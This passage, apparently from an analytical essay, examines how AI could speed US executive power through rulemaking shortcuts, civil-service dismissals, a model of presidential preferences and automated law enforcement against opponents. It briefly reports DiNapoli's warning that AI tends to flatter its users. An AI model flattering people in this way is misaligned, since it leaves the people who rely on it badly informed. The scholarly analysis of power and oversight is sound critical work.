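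The Union of Concerned Scientists counted that agencies issued about 31% of their final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Many such rules are routine, so the share alone does not prove abuse. Hart-Curran and Kranz are more concerned with how far the administration has stretched the exemptions from notice and comment. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department removed its rules against practices that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. It relied on the exemption for grants, because the civil rights law behind the rules applies to organisations that receive federal money.

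In the fastest case, Trump ordered the Energy Department on 9 April 2025 to repeal a rule on how much water showerheads may release, and the department published the repeal six days later. The department's only explanation was that the president had ordered the repeal. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all showerheads already met the old standard. In December 2025 a federal court rejected the same explanation from agencies that had paused approvals for wind farms.

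The Transportation Department's procedural rule took 346 days to go from proposal to publication. The Energy Department avoided nearly all of that delay by skipping the procedure, and it had so little to draft that faster drafting could hardly have helped. An agency that follows the full procedure must wait two months or more for comments and the effective date, even if it drafts with AI. It can avoid both waits if it has good cause, with or without AI.

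Some statutes let the president act without any rulemaking. The Clean Air Act allows two-year exemptions from certain pollution standards if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. Trump was the first president to use this power, and his exemption for coke ovens shows the risk of acting this quickly. In July 2025 the EPA postponed new standards for the ovens because it considered the deadlines infeasible. In October it reversed itself, saying the plants would have no serious trouble complying. In November Trump exempted all of them, saying the standards were impossible to meet. A normal comment period might have settled whether the plants could comply before the government acted.

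The administration has also turned to the courts and Congress. It has asked courts to cancel rules that it no longer wants to defend, but two appeals courts have refused such requests. Congress can veto a rule quickly under the Congressional Review Act, but this takes a simple majority in both houses. In 2025 it used this power on rules that were years old.

### The immigration appeals ruling

The rule on immigration appeals matters more for executive power than the one on showerheads, because it weakened a check on officials' decisions. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim final rule that changed how the Board of Immigration Appeals reviews deportation orders. Under it, many people would have lost their appeals by default. The department took no comments beforehand, claiming that the rule concerned internal procedure and foreign affairs.

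In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, a federal district court in Washington rejected both claims for the central parts of the rule. It held that those parts were more than internal procedure because they had substantive effects on people outside the government. It also found that the government's view of foreign affairs would exempt almost any immigration rule. The court struck down the parts that had needed public comment first and left the rest in place. The government appealed on 8 May, about three months after issuing the rule.

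The exemptions therefore have limits that courts will enforce, sometimes quickly. But the court objected to the missing procedure, so the department could propose the same changes again and take comments. Notice and comment can delay a rule like this and force the government to defend it in public, but it does not give the public a veto.

In other cases the government has avoided a ruling on the missing procedure. In July 2025 the EPA issued interim rules that postponed pollution deadlines for oil and gas producers and for steelworks, and in December it replaced them with final rules. A federal appeals court then dismissed the challenges to both interim rules as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. AI could make this tactic more effective. If an agency can use it to sort comments and write the final rule in three weeks instead of five months, a court has much less time to rule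 on the interim one.

The administration's boldest theory, that agencies can repeal unlawful rules without public comment, could matter even more. Since February 2025 the White House has pressed agencies to do this for rules made unlawful by ten recent Supreme Court decisions. A tool like SweetREX could list many candidates within days, and if courts accepted the theory, an agency could repeal hundreds of rules within weeks. However, Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had tried it, and they doubt that it is lawful. An agency that changes its reading of a statute usually still has a choice about what to do, and it has to explain that choice. A 2026 appeals court decision was more lenient towards an agency that the law had left with no choice, so the question isn't fully settled.

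### Limits on what agencies can do with faster drafts

An agency's rule cannot exceed the statute that authorizes it, even if the agency uses AI or an exemption. No federal statute lets an agency postpone an election or dismiss a judge, so rulemaking alone cannot give a president the kind of control that Orbán and Bukele gained. Rulemaking can, however, remove smaller checks, such as a meaningful appeal against deportation.

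Courts have also become stricter about statutory limits. Until 2024 they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the statute means. Early figures from Dobkin and colleagues suggest the government now wins about half of these disputes, down from about 70%. An agency that uses AI to find the limits of its powers should expect to lose fairly often.

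Agencies must also give reasons. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court required agencies to consider the important aspects of a problem and explain changes in policy. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any decision, but those reasons have to fit the evidence the agency collected. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that a lot of words do not necessarily make a high-quality government decision.

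Using AI to analyse public comments creates a more specific risk, because agencies have a duty to answer them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI for this analysis. Former federal officials warn in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, that courts may overturn actions that involve such tools. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar worries that AI could make agency decisions harder to defend. With SweetREX, staff would choose among arguments that the tool had grouped. If the tool missed an important objection, staff might never see it, and a court could strike down the rule because the agency had not answered it.

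In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly check. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, would rule out AI wherever checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision an AI system cites, but checking that it fits all relevant decisions is much harder. Comment summaries are difficult to check because the obvious way is to read all the comments. Ascher suggests that agencies run AI tools on past rulemakings and compare the results with what staff wrote at the time.

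His case depends partly on how often models make mistakes, and he accepts that such judgements soon go out of date. Models have improved since he wrote, although they still fell short in Epoch AI's tests of office work. The law also doesn't require agencies to follow the limit he recommends. An agency can publish drafts that nobody has read carefully, and Zerzan's remark that the Transportation Department was "flooding the zone" suggests that some officials care more about volume than careful review. Such rules would be more likely to fail in court, but many would take effect before a court ruled.

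### Finding out which rules AI wrote

A challenger cannot attack a rule over an agency's improper use of AI without knowing that the agency used it. Dooling points out, in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not acknowledge using AI for particular rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their work properly unless someone shows otherwise. That was more reasonable when agencies clearly controlled the writing of their own rules. Dooling thinks that the use of contractors had already weakened this assumption and that AI destroys it.

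Outsiders have had to request records about agencies' use of AI. Government Executive (2025) reported that the nonprofit Democracy Forward filed freedom of information requests about AI analysis of comments on a proposed civil service rule. Agencies themselves may not know everything about the models they use. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the standard terms for buying commercial products do not let the government demand details of how a model was trained. It concludes that an agency generally cannot buy a model on those terms, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the APA.

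The problem Dooling describes affects only some legal challenges. A court can still strike down a rule that exceeds its statute, ignores a serious comment or gives poor reasons, regardless of who wrote it. But challengers would find it much harder to prove that no official made the underlying decision. This gap is serious for the argument about AI and power because a president could move policy choices from career staff to a model without anyone outside the agency knowing.

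### The case for faster rulemaking

Caputo rejects the idea that slow procedures keep agencies under control. He argues that courts, Congress and presidents have added requirements for more than a century and removed very few. Organised groups with good lawyers use the comment stage to prepare lawsuits, and agencies write their preambles to survive those lawsuits rather than to inform the public. For example, a construction company that threatens to sue over a pollution rule has far more influence than the children with asthma who will breathe the air.

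Caputo wants both agencies and their overseers to use AI. Agencies could use it to process comments, while courts, Congress and the public use it to question records too long for them to read. In return, agencies would document the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they rely on. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applied, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

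He makes a good case that delay and accountability are different. But his argument gives little support to the current use of exemptions, which removes the public's chance to object without adding any of the checks he proposes. Slow procedures have also protected existing rules from sudden repeal, including rules that limit what officials can do.

In April 2026, three months after the report on its plans for Gemini, the Transportation Department published a rule about its own rulemaking. It requires an extra round of comment on any rule that would cost the economy $100 million a year or eliminate 75,000 jobs over five years. Rules with much larger costs can require formal hearings. The department must publish or summarise any complaints that it uses to justify a rule, and its guidance documents may not impose new legal duties. The department defended these steps in the preamble, predicting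 that they would cause minimal delay and saying that it does its best work with "robust public input".

These safeguards would do little to slow a campaign of repeals. The thresholds are based on costs and lost jobs, so a repeal that saves businesses money would probably not reach them. The same rule requires the department to identify ten existing burdens for removal whenever it issues a significant new regulation. The safeguards are also easy to remove. The department repealed an earlier version in 2021. Because the safeguards concern its own procedures, it could probably repeal them again without asking for comments.

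## Mass dismissals and the replacement of officials by AI

A new rule changes little until officials apply it, and officials can stall, leak or refuse. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

A ruler who wants an obedient bureaucracy has to identify unwilling officials, remove them, and get their work done some other way. US law determines how quickly officials can be removed, and AI has little effect on that. AI could help more with identifying these officials and doing their work, but since 2025 the US government has lost staff much faster than AI has taken over their jobs.

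### How US officials lose their jobs

Congress began protecting career staff from political dismissal in 1883. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency that wants to dismiss such an employee must normally give 30 days' written notice, consider the employee's reply and show that the dismissal will promote "the efficiency of the service". The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal outside the agency. Other ways of removing staff are quicker or can remove more people at once.

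| Route | Who it reaches | Minimum notice | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for cause | Most career staff | 30 days | In force |
| Layoff | Staff whose posts an agency cuts | 60 days, or 30 with approval | New rules since 2 September |
| Schedule Policy/Career | About 8,000 employees | None | In force since June, under challenge in court |
| "Article II" firing | Any official, according to the administration | None | Rejected by district courts |
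| Removal of commissioners | Heads of dozens of agencies | None | Upheld in June, except at the Federal Reserve |

The notice period for a layoff is the same for ten people as for ten thousand, because all the notices run at once. An agency that has the money and the legal grounds could therefore lay off a whole division in two months without any AI.

The largest reduction came from voluntary resignations, not dismissals. In January 2025 the administration sent federal employees an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. By that summer about 154,000 people had accepted this offer or similar ones. Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has since written this use of paid leave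 into its regulations. The method is fast because employees agree to leave, so the agency needs no cause and faces few appeals. But the agency can't use it to target particular officials, and anyone determined to resist can decline the offer.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Schedule Policy/Career is a new category of posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will. Trump ordered its creation on the first day of his second term, reviving a plan from 2020 called Schedule F. The Office of Personnel Management first had to issue a rule. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) reports that the office received more than 40,000 comments, 94% of them opposed. The rule took effect in March 2026. On 3 June, more than sixteen months after ordering the category's creation, Trump signed an order with a 229-page list of posts, and agencies had seven days to make the transfers.

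The order covers about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. OPM originally estimated 50,000. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 97% of the positions are at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale. A senior official told MeriTalk that the administration had no plans at that point to add more. Bednar, a law professor who works with Rozenshtein on AI and presidential power, suspects that the administration started with senior posts because including them is easiest to defend in court, and that it will extend the list if it wins. Unions and other groups are challenging the scheme, partly on the grounds that job protections are a form of property and the scheme takes them away without notice or a hearing.

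Eight thousand people are only about 0.3% of the federal workforce, but they include the lawyers who decide whether an agency's actions are legal and staff who manage hiring and budgets, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. The Office of Management and Budget, which contains the office that reviews draft rules, listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

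The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* defends the order as essential to democratic self-government, because voters elect the president and the president depends on these officials. OPM adds that agencies need a practical way to dismiss staff who bring partisanship into their work. Both arguments are reasonable for people who shape policy, but much weaker for a lawyer whose job is to tell the agency when a policy is illegal, since the threat of dismissal makes that advice less reliable.

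### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. A statute allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause, and the Supreme Court had upheld it in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Constitution vests "the executive power" in one president. An official who issues binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf is using that power, so the president must be able to remove the official at will. The leaders of dozens of agencies have similar protections, which are now unlikely to survive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors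 because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

When Trump dismissed Slaughter, both the statute and the precedent forbade it. The Court let the dismissal stand in the meantime, and fifteen months later it held that the statute had been unconstitutional, so the dismissal turned out to be lawful. A president who expects to win such a case can therefore act before the Court confirms that the action is legal, and observers may not be able to tell at the time whether a step in a takeover is lawful.

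The president still needs the Senate to confirm a new commissioner. Congress could also require a quorum before a commission can act, as some statutes already do, and the Senate could then block the commission's work by refusing to confirm anyone. The president alone can therefore disable a commission, but may need the Senate's help to use it. Congress could also take powers away from these agencies, although Justice Gorsuch noted that this would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

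### Career staff after Slaughter

The Court did not decide whether the president can personally dismiss "inferior officers", who exercise government power under a superior's supervision, or ordinary civil servants. The administration has claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency, already allows this regardless of the civil service statutes. SDNY Blog describes an early ruling against the administration, in which Judge Jesse Furman could not find one such dismissal of a career civil servant between 1883 and 1978.

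The case concerned Maurene Comey, a prosecutor in Manhattan and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy. The Justice Department dismissed her in July 2025, citing only Article II. Whisnant (2026) reports in *Obama judge rebukes Trump DOJ over firing of James Comey’s daughter* that Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful on 26 October 2026. He ordered retroactive reinstatement and back pay, but only up to December 2025, when Comey appeared to have taken another job. Although the government lost, it had kept her out of the office for fifteen months by the time of the ruling.

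Other district judges have taken similar positions since *Slaughter*. In *Comans*, according to Lawfare, Judge Nachmanoff considered whether limits on removing an inferior officer prevent presidents from fulfilling their constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no.'" In early December, a judge allowed an immigration judge fired under Article II to challenge the dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). These rulings do not bind the Supreme Court, whose reasoning in *Slaughter* could extend to lower-ranking officials.

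A protection is also weaker if nobody independent can enforce it. Ascher, in *A Victory for Federal Workers in the Fourth Circuit*, writes that after Trump removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the board had too few members to decide federal employees' complaints, even though the statute sent most of those complaints there.

The administration has since moved appeals about layoffs, probationary dismissals and suitability (a person's fitness for government work) to OPM, under rules that OPM (2026) explained to agencies in August. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* that OPM can also remove employees of other agencies over suitability and conduct. OPM can therefore both remove someone and hear the appeal in suitability cases, although OPM promises in its guide to keep the staff who handle removals apart from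 those who handle appeals.

OPM will decide most appeals on paper, with no general right to a hearing. It aims to issue a first decision within 120 days in layoff cases and 60 days in the others. It took on this work shortly after losing a third of its staff (Heckman 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*). Its guide does not mention AI, but a small staff deciding written appeals from standard templates would have an obvious use for it.

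### Choosing whom to dismiss

In his lecture, Rozenshtein said that DOGE had used Meta's language model Llama 2 to review and classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" email. Employees accepted the email's resignation offer by replying with the word "resign", so sorting the replies mostly meant counting volunteers, not deciding who should leave.

A later email, which asked employees to list five things they had done that week, would have been more useful for choosing whom to dismiss. Rozenshtein said DOGE used AI to judge from the replies whether employees' work was critical. But in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, he connected Llama 2 with these replies rather than the resignation replies. He also said he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got. Wired's May 2025 report was about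 the resignation replies, which fits the lecture better. Neither account establishes that anyone lost a job because of a model's output.

Rozenshtein's larger point, which doesn't depend on this episode, is that a model able to judge whether someone's work is critical can also look for signs of disloyalty in their emails. AI could read the correspondence of two million people, which no human office could do. The government manages its employees' accounts, employees have little legal privacy at work, and Meta cannot withdraw an open model that anyone can download.

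It is less clear that the government could lawfully act on the results. Even probationary employees, who have the weakest protection, can appeal a dismissal made for partisan reasons. An agency would need some other ground, and the layoff rules limit its choice of whom to dismiss. Under the formula in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), each of an employee's last three performance ratings earns seven points if outstanding, five for the next grade down, three if fully successful and none below that. Veterans get three extra points, or five if they have a serious service-related disability. Employees with the lowest totals are laid off first. A non-veteran with three fully successful ratings has nine points, while a veteran with such a disability and the same ratings has 14.

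Agencies can automate layoffs with a spreadsheet. The Defense Department wrote a program called AutoRIF for this purpose more than two decades ago, and Wired reported in February 2025 that DOGE engineers were working on its code. Under the layoff rules, when a laid-off employee has a right to a more junior colleague's job, the agency may not judge the employee's skills mainly by an automated questionnaire in which employees rate themselves. This restriction doesn't prevent an agency from using AI to decide which posts to abolish.

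That decision gives an agency most of its freedom to target people. Employees compete to keep their jobs only within a "competitive area", usually a unit on the organisation chart, and if the agency abolishes the whole unit within 180 days, it doesn't have to rank anyone. Software could search for the boundary that includes as many unwanted employees as possible. To draw a new boundary shortly before the layoffs, the agency would need an organisational reason and OPM's approval, but a president who controls OPM should have little trouble getting that approval.

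### Turkey after July 2016

A government can choose and remove people quickly without modern AI, as Turkey's did after the attempted coup of 15 July 2016. The next day, the country's council of judges suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. Within a week the government had declared a state of emergency, which allowed the cabinet, chaired by President Erdoğan, to issue decrees with the force of law. Officials attached lists of names to these decrees, and everyone listed lost their job when the decree was published, without a hearing or individual reasons. A single decree of 1 September, less than seven weeks after the coup attempt, removed about 50,000 people. By the time the emergency ended in July 2018, the decrees had removed more than 125,000.

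The lists appeared so quickly that Johannes Hahn, then the EU's enlargement commissioner, said within days that someone seemed to have prepared them in advance. The government had been in conflict with the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which it blamed for the coup, since at least 2013, and had probably done much of the sorting before the emergency began. It also used simple markers of membership, such as an account at a particular bank or use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock. These markers were unreliable, and in December 2017 prosecutors admitted that they had wrongly linked 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock because other apps had redirected the phones to its server.

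Appeals were much slower. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in October 2016 that it had no power to review emergency decrees. The government created an appeals commission in January 2017, which started taking applications that July and issued its first decisions in December, seventeen months after the coup attempt. At the end of 2018, about 75,000 cases were still pending. When the commission finished in January 2023, it had received 127,292 applications and accepted 17,960 of them, about 14%.

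Turkey could dismiss people quickly because the law allowed a single decree to remove any number of them. An American president can't override the civil service statutes by decree, and a better way of choosing whom to dismiss would not change that. It might not have saved the Turkish government much time either, although it could have reduced the number of mistakes if the government had wanted to avoid them.

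AI could have made more difference to the reasons given for dismissals. The Venice Commission objected that the Turkish lists of dismissed officials gave no individual justification. Writing 125,000 justifications by hand would have taken years, but a language model could draft them in days. Similarly, an American agency dismissing employees for cause could use AI to search their files for real misconduct and draft thousands of notices, each with its own evidence. The 30-day notice periods would all run at the same time. If the agency searched only the files of suspected opponents, its motive would be unlawful, but an employee who had broken a rule would find that motive hard to prove.

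This is the most plausible way for AI to speed up lawful dismissals, because the amount of work involved has been the limit here. Dismissed employees could still appeal. The Merit Systems Protection Board resolved only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in the 2025 financial year, and thousands of new cases would slow it further. A backlog would hurt the employees more than the government, since they would usually be off the payroll while they waited.

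Turkey also had to fill the posts of the officials it dismissed. Reuters calculated in 2020 that at least 45% of the country's judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less.

### A model of the president's preferences

With an obedient AI system, a ruler could dismiss officials without having to recruit replacements. Schneier and Sanders thought Trump's purge might be the last one any president would need, because later presidents could change the software instead. Under Rozenshtein's less drastic proposal, officials would keep their jobs but lose some of their independence.

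In the interview with Goldsmith, he compared his model of the president's views to an oracle that officials would have to consult before each decision. The model would give more weight to the president's recent statements than to older ones. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and use the corrections to keep it accurate.

The model could also decide individual cases, such as benefit claims and asylum applications. Rozenshtein guesses that these decisions make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. He thinks it would be easy to build a system that scores every asylum application, and a president could then make the scoring stricter or more generous. A president who made the system refuse everyone would still be breaking the asylum statute.

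Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes well enough. His example was a military strike on a boat from Venezuela in September 2025, after which a commander ordered a second strike. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second one. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have approved it if it caused no bad publicity. The two specialists on the presidency disagreed about what Trump wanted even after he had said it, so it is hard to know what the model should learn.

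Rozenshtein replied that the model would help least in such famous cases, because the people around the president already pay close attention to them. On obscure matters, the model would only have to follow the president's wishes more closely than the official who now decides. That is a much lower standard, and a reasonable one if control is the only aim. But Goldsmith pointed out that presidents learn new facts from officials. A president might therefore prefer several models, each trained on a trusted expert such as the secretary of defence. Rozenshtein agreed that this was possible and thought it would still strengthen the president.

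Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the US government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it might take a long time, and made the more modest claim that giving a president even 10% more control would matter a great deal. The two Health and Human Services tools that look for conflicts with the president's orders are a small step in this direction, but they check for one policy, which is far easier than predicting a president's opinion on everything.

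### Information for the president

Officials also have power because they know things the president doesn't. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that AI will change the presidency more by bringing information up to the president than by passing the president's preferences down to officials. He imagines one system in the Oval Office, connected to separate AI agents that each read part of the government's classified and unclassified data. Each agent might cover one department or one task, such as legal analysis or arguing against a plan. The president would question the system directly. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy could have asked it to assess his options after hearing from his advisers.

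DiNapoli considers such a system inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI for similar purposes. Few laws would prevent it, because most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't bind the president. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches would still limit surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act would probably require the White House to keep some of the system's questions and answers.

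Rozenshtein's model would make it harder for officials to depart from the president's wishes, or, under DiNapoli's, to withhold information from the president. A president with DiNapoli's system could find out within minutes which office was stalling an order, and then use the dismissal powers that *Slaughter* confirmed. This system seems more achievable than one that predicts the president's views on every permit, because it mostly involves searching and summarising documents. DOGE tried something similar with people when it sent teams into agencies to extract their data.

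Still, the system could read only what officials had written down, and officials who know it reads everything may write less. DiNapoli himself warns that AI tends to flatter its users, which could leave a president badly informed about the resistance the system was supposed to reveal.

### Decisions that need a human officer

The law reserves some decisions to particular people. DiNapoli notes that the Justice Department has long held that only the president can decide whether to sign a bill, and asks whether a president who simply followed an AI system's advice would be abdicating that duty. Below the president, only "Officers of the United States," appointed as the Constitution prescribes, may hold the government's significant powers, such as issuing regulations. DiNapoli leaves open whether an AI agent that effectively replaced a cabinet member would count as such an officer. There is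 no procedure for nominating an AI agent, so a president who wanted to stay within the law would keep a human in the post.

This requirement might not slow the government much. One loyal officer could sign hundreds of decisions a day prepared by software, and, as with AI-written rules, a challenger would struggle to show that nobody had really considered them. The law would still require a few thousand willing people at the top, but not the many people below them who now do the work and sometimes refuse to. Removing those people would strengthen the president only if the AI systems carried out the president's orders.

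### What the cuts have cost

If AI could already replace officials, agencies that lost staff should have kept working much as before. The American Institute of Physics reports that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. The clearest saving from automation so far, at the Defense Logistics Agency, is equivalent to about 150 full-time jobs.

A union-led survey reported by Government Executive in December 2026 found that the State Department's diplomatic workforce had shrunk by about 25% and that the remaining diplomats had to take on more work. The department's own chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. If every remaining diplomat saved that much time, it would make up for about 4 of the 25 percentage points lost. Some agencies have had to undo some of their cuts. The Education Department's research institute, for example, rehired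 researchers and restored contracts it had cancelled.

These figures are evidence against the claim that AI already lets a president do without officials. They don't show that the president has lost power overall, because a president doesn't need every agency to function. When the Merit Systems Protection Board could no longer decide cases, for example, the administration faced fewer obstacles. A government can already weaken a watchdog without AI by removing its members or staff. It needs AI only for agencies whose work it still wants done, such as those that collect taxes or enforce immigration law, because losing staff there would otherwise reduce its power.

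Some dismissed employees returned. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the administration sent layoff notices to thousands of employees. The law that ended the shutdown ordered agencies to reverse the notices. Heckman (2026) reports in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* that the administration later withdrew the policy behind them. The reversal was quick because Congress had to pass a spending bill and could attach the order to it.

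The roughly 25,000 probationary employees dismissed in February 2025 fared worse. Agencies took many of them back that March under court orders, often on paid leave, until higher courts suspended the orders. In September 2025 a judge ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the dismissals, but he did not order reinstatement, partly because so many of the employees had found other work. The government has appealed the ruling. In August 2026, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*, it argued that OPM had acted within its powers and that the workers were "simply out of luck".

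## Automated enforcement of laws already on the books

A government can enforce an existing law without a vote in Congress, a comment period or new appointments. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far more regulations, and no administration has ever had the staff to enforce them all. If gaining power lawfully has been slow because of a shortage of labour, AI should make the most difference in enforcement.

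Governments have already used automated systems to enforce laws on a large scale, and these systems worked fast. But in two well-documented cases, in Australia and Michigan, officials gained much of that speed by skipping steps the law required.

### From data to penalty

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Joining data | Matching records across agencies | Legal permission to share some records |
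| Detecting violations | Almost all of it | Checking doubtful matches |
| Choosing targets | Ranking and sorting | Little, unless officials review each case |
| Issuing notices | Drafting and sending | The period for a reply |
| Imposing penalties | Fines, lost benefits, cancelled visas | Arrests, trials, detention |
| Hearing appeals | Summaries and draft decisions | Judges and hearings |

The early steps of enforcement are already quick. Rozenshtein says that FINRA, the US financial industry's self-regulator, uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. He also says that Palantir's software joins databases from dozens of agencies in real time. Language models can also read material that older software could not sort, such as letters, social media posts and case notes.

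How fast the later steps go depends on the penalty. An agency can stop a benefit, keep a tax refund or cancel a visa by changing its own records. To imprison someone, the government needs a charge, a conviction and a cell. To deport someone, it usually needs officers to make an arrest, an immigration judge and a seat on a plane. Suppose that in one day a system finds 500,000 people who have overstayed their visas, and the immigration courts can decide 1,000 cases a day. Deciding all the cases would take 500 working days, or about two years, even if the system found the people faster.

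The penalty also determines whom the delay hurts. A government has to wait for a judge before it can deport someone, but when an agency stops someone's benefits, that person has to wait for the appeal, as a dismissed official does. Automated enforcement therefore works fastest against people who depend on the government for money or permission.

### Total enforcement

Rozenshtein argues that existing doctrine would let a president enforce every law against everyone who breaks it. He starts from cases such as *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of lethal injection drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review such refusals, partly because agencies have to decide how to spend limited resources. Rozenshtein points out that once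 AI can find every violation, the government will no longer have to leave some of them alone, though it could still choose to.

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president could call total enforcement a thorough way of doing this, or even argue that the clause requires it. In Rozenshtein's example, the president orders the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build one system that identifies every visa overstay, and immigration officers carry out the system's instructions without setting their own priorities.

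The claim that a president may do this is fairly sound, since courts have generally let agencies apply a valid law to everyone who breaks it, but the claim that a president must do it is much weaker. Cheap AI would address only one of the Court's reasons in *Heckler*, which was limited resources. The Court also compared an agency's refusal to act with a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which courts have long left to the executive, and noted that an agency that does nothing isn't coercing anyone.

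Total enforcement would also make old penalties harsher than Congress intended. Rozenshtein argues that lawmakers set heavy penalties because they expected officials to pursue serious cases and ignore most trivial ones. If a statute sets a fine of $1,000 and officials catch one offender in a hundred, offenders pay $10 on average. If AI catches all of them, the average rises to $1,000, although no legislator has voted for an increase. Fewer people would then break the law, but to restore the old balance Congress would have to pass a new statute, which the president could veto.

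Enforcing every law against everyone would punish a president's supporters too. The ability to enforce every law is therefore more useful to a power-seeking president who uses it only against some people.

### Enforcement against opponents

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully get, including purchased data, public camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for further information and recommends cases for prosecution. O'Keefe thinks it would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could use it to examine its opponents systematically and ignore its allies. O'Keefe wants Congress to approve any such system before the government uses it.

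In this example the offences are real, the government collected the data lawfully, and each prosecution could follow the normal procedure. The campaign could therefore meet the standard of formal legality, which does not depend on purpose. Choosing people for prosecution because of their political views would still be unconstitutional, but the motive would be hard to prove, as with the dismissal of officials for misconduct.

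O'Keefe notes that defences of selective or vindictive prosecution are hard to win. Under several Supreme Court decisions, courts presume that prosecutors act properly, and a defendant who claims selective prosecution has to show that the government left similar people alone and chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race or political opinion. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine offered evidence that all 24 such cases the local federal defender's office closed in one year had involved black defendants. The Court held that this did not even entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the government could have prosecuted but did not. A defendant may therefore need evidence about the government's choices before a judge will order it to disclose its own records of them.

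Motive is just as hard to prove. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted young men for refusing to register for a possible military draft, but only if they had told it about their refusal or other people had reported them. It therefore mostly prosecuted outspoken opponents of the draft. David Wayte, who had written letters of protest, lost because he could not show that the government had chosen him for his protest, and not just because his letters made him easy to find. Vindictive prosecution is similarly hard to prove, because the defendant usually has to show that the prosecutor brought the charge as punishment for using a legal right, and prosecutors rarely write that down. Under a 1999 decision, people who are in the country unlawfully generally cannot use selective enforcement as a defence against deportation at all.

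AI might help some defendants. A government that can find every offender equally easily can no longer say that it prosecuted the ones it happened to notice. A system that searched everyone's records would produce a list of the offenders officials had ignored, which defendants could use to make the comparison that *Armstrong* requires. But a defendant would have to know that the list existed and persuade a judge to order its release, and the government could avoid creating one by searching only its opponents' records.

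Even a defendant who won would only get the case dismissed. Under *Heckler*, a court would normally refuse to make the government act against its allies. In 2023 the Supreme Court also refused to let two states challenge the federal government's priorities for immigration arrests.

Criminal cases have checks that software cannot perform. A grand jury normally has to approve a federal felony charge, and a trial jury has to convict unanimously. These checks protect people less from investigation than from prison, and an investigation can drain an opponent's time and money even if no charge follows.

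### Robodebt and MiDAS

The two best-known failures of automated enforcement show how much enforcement a government can carry out with very simple software, and how long it can take to stop it. Neither involved anything like current AI, and the government was not pursuing its opponents in either case.

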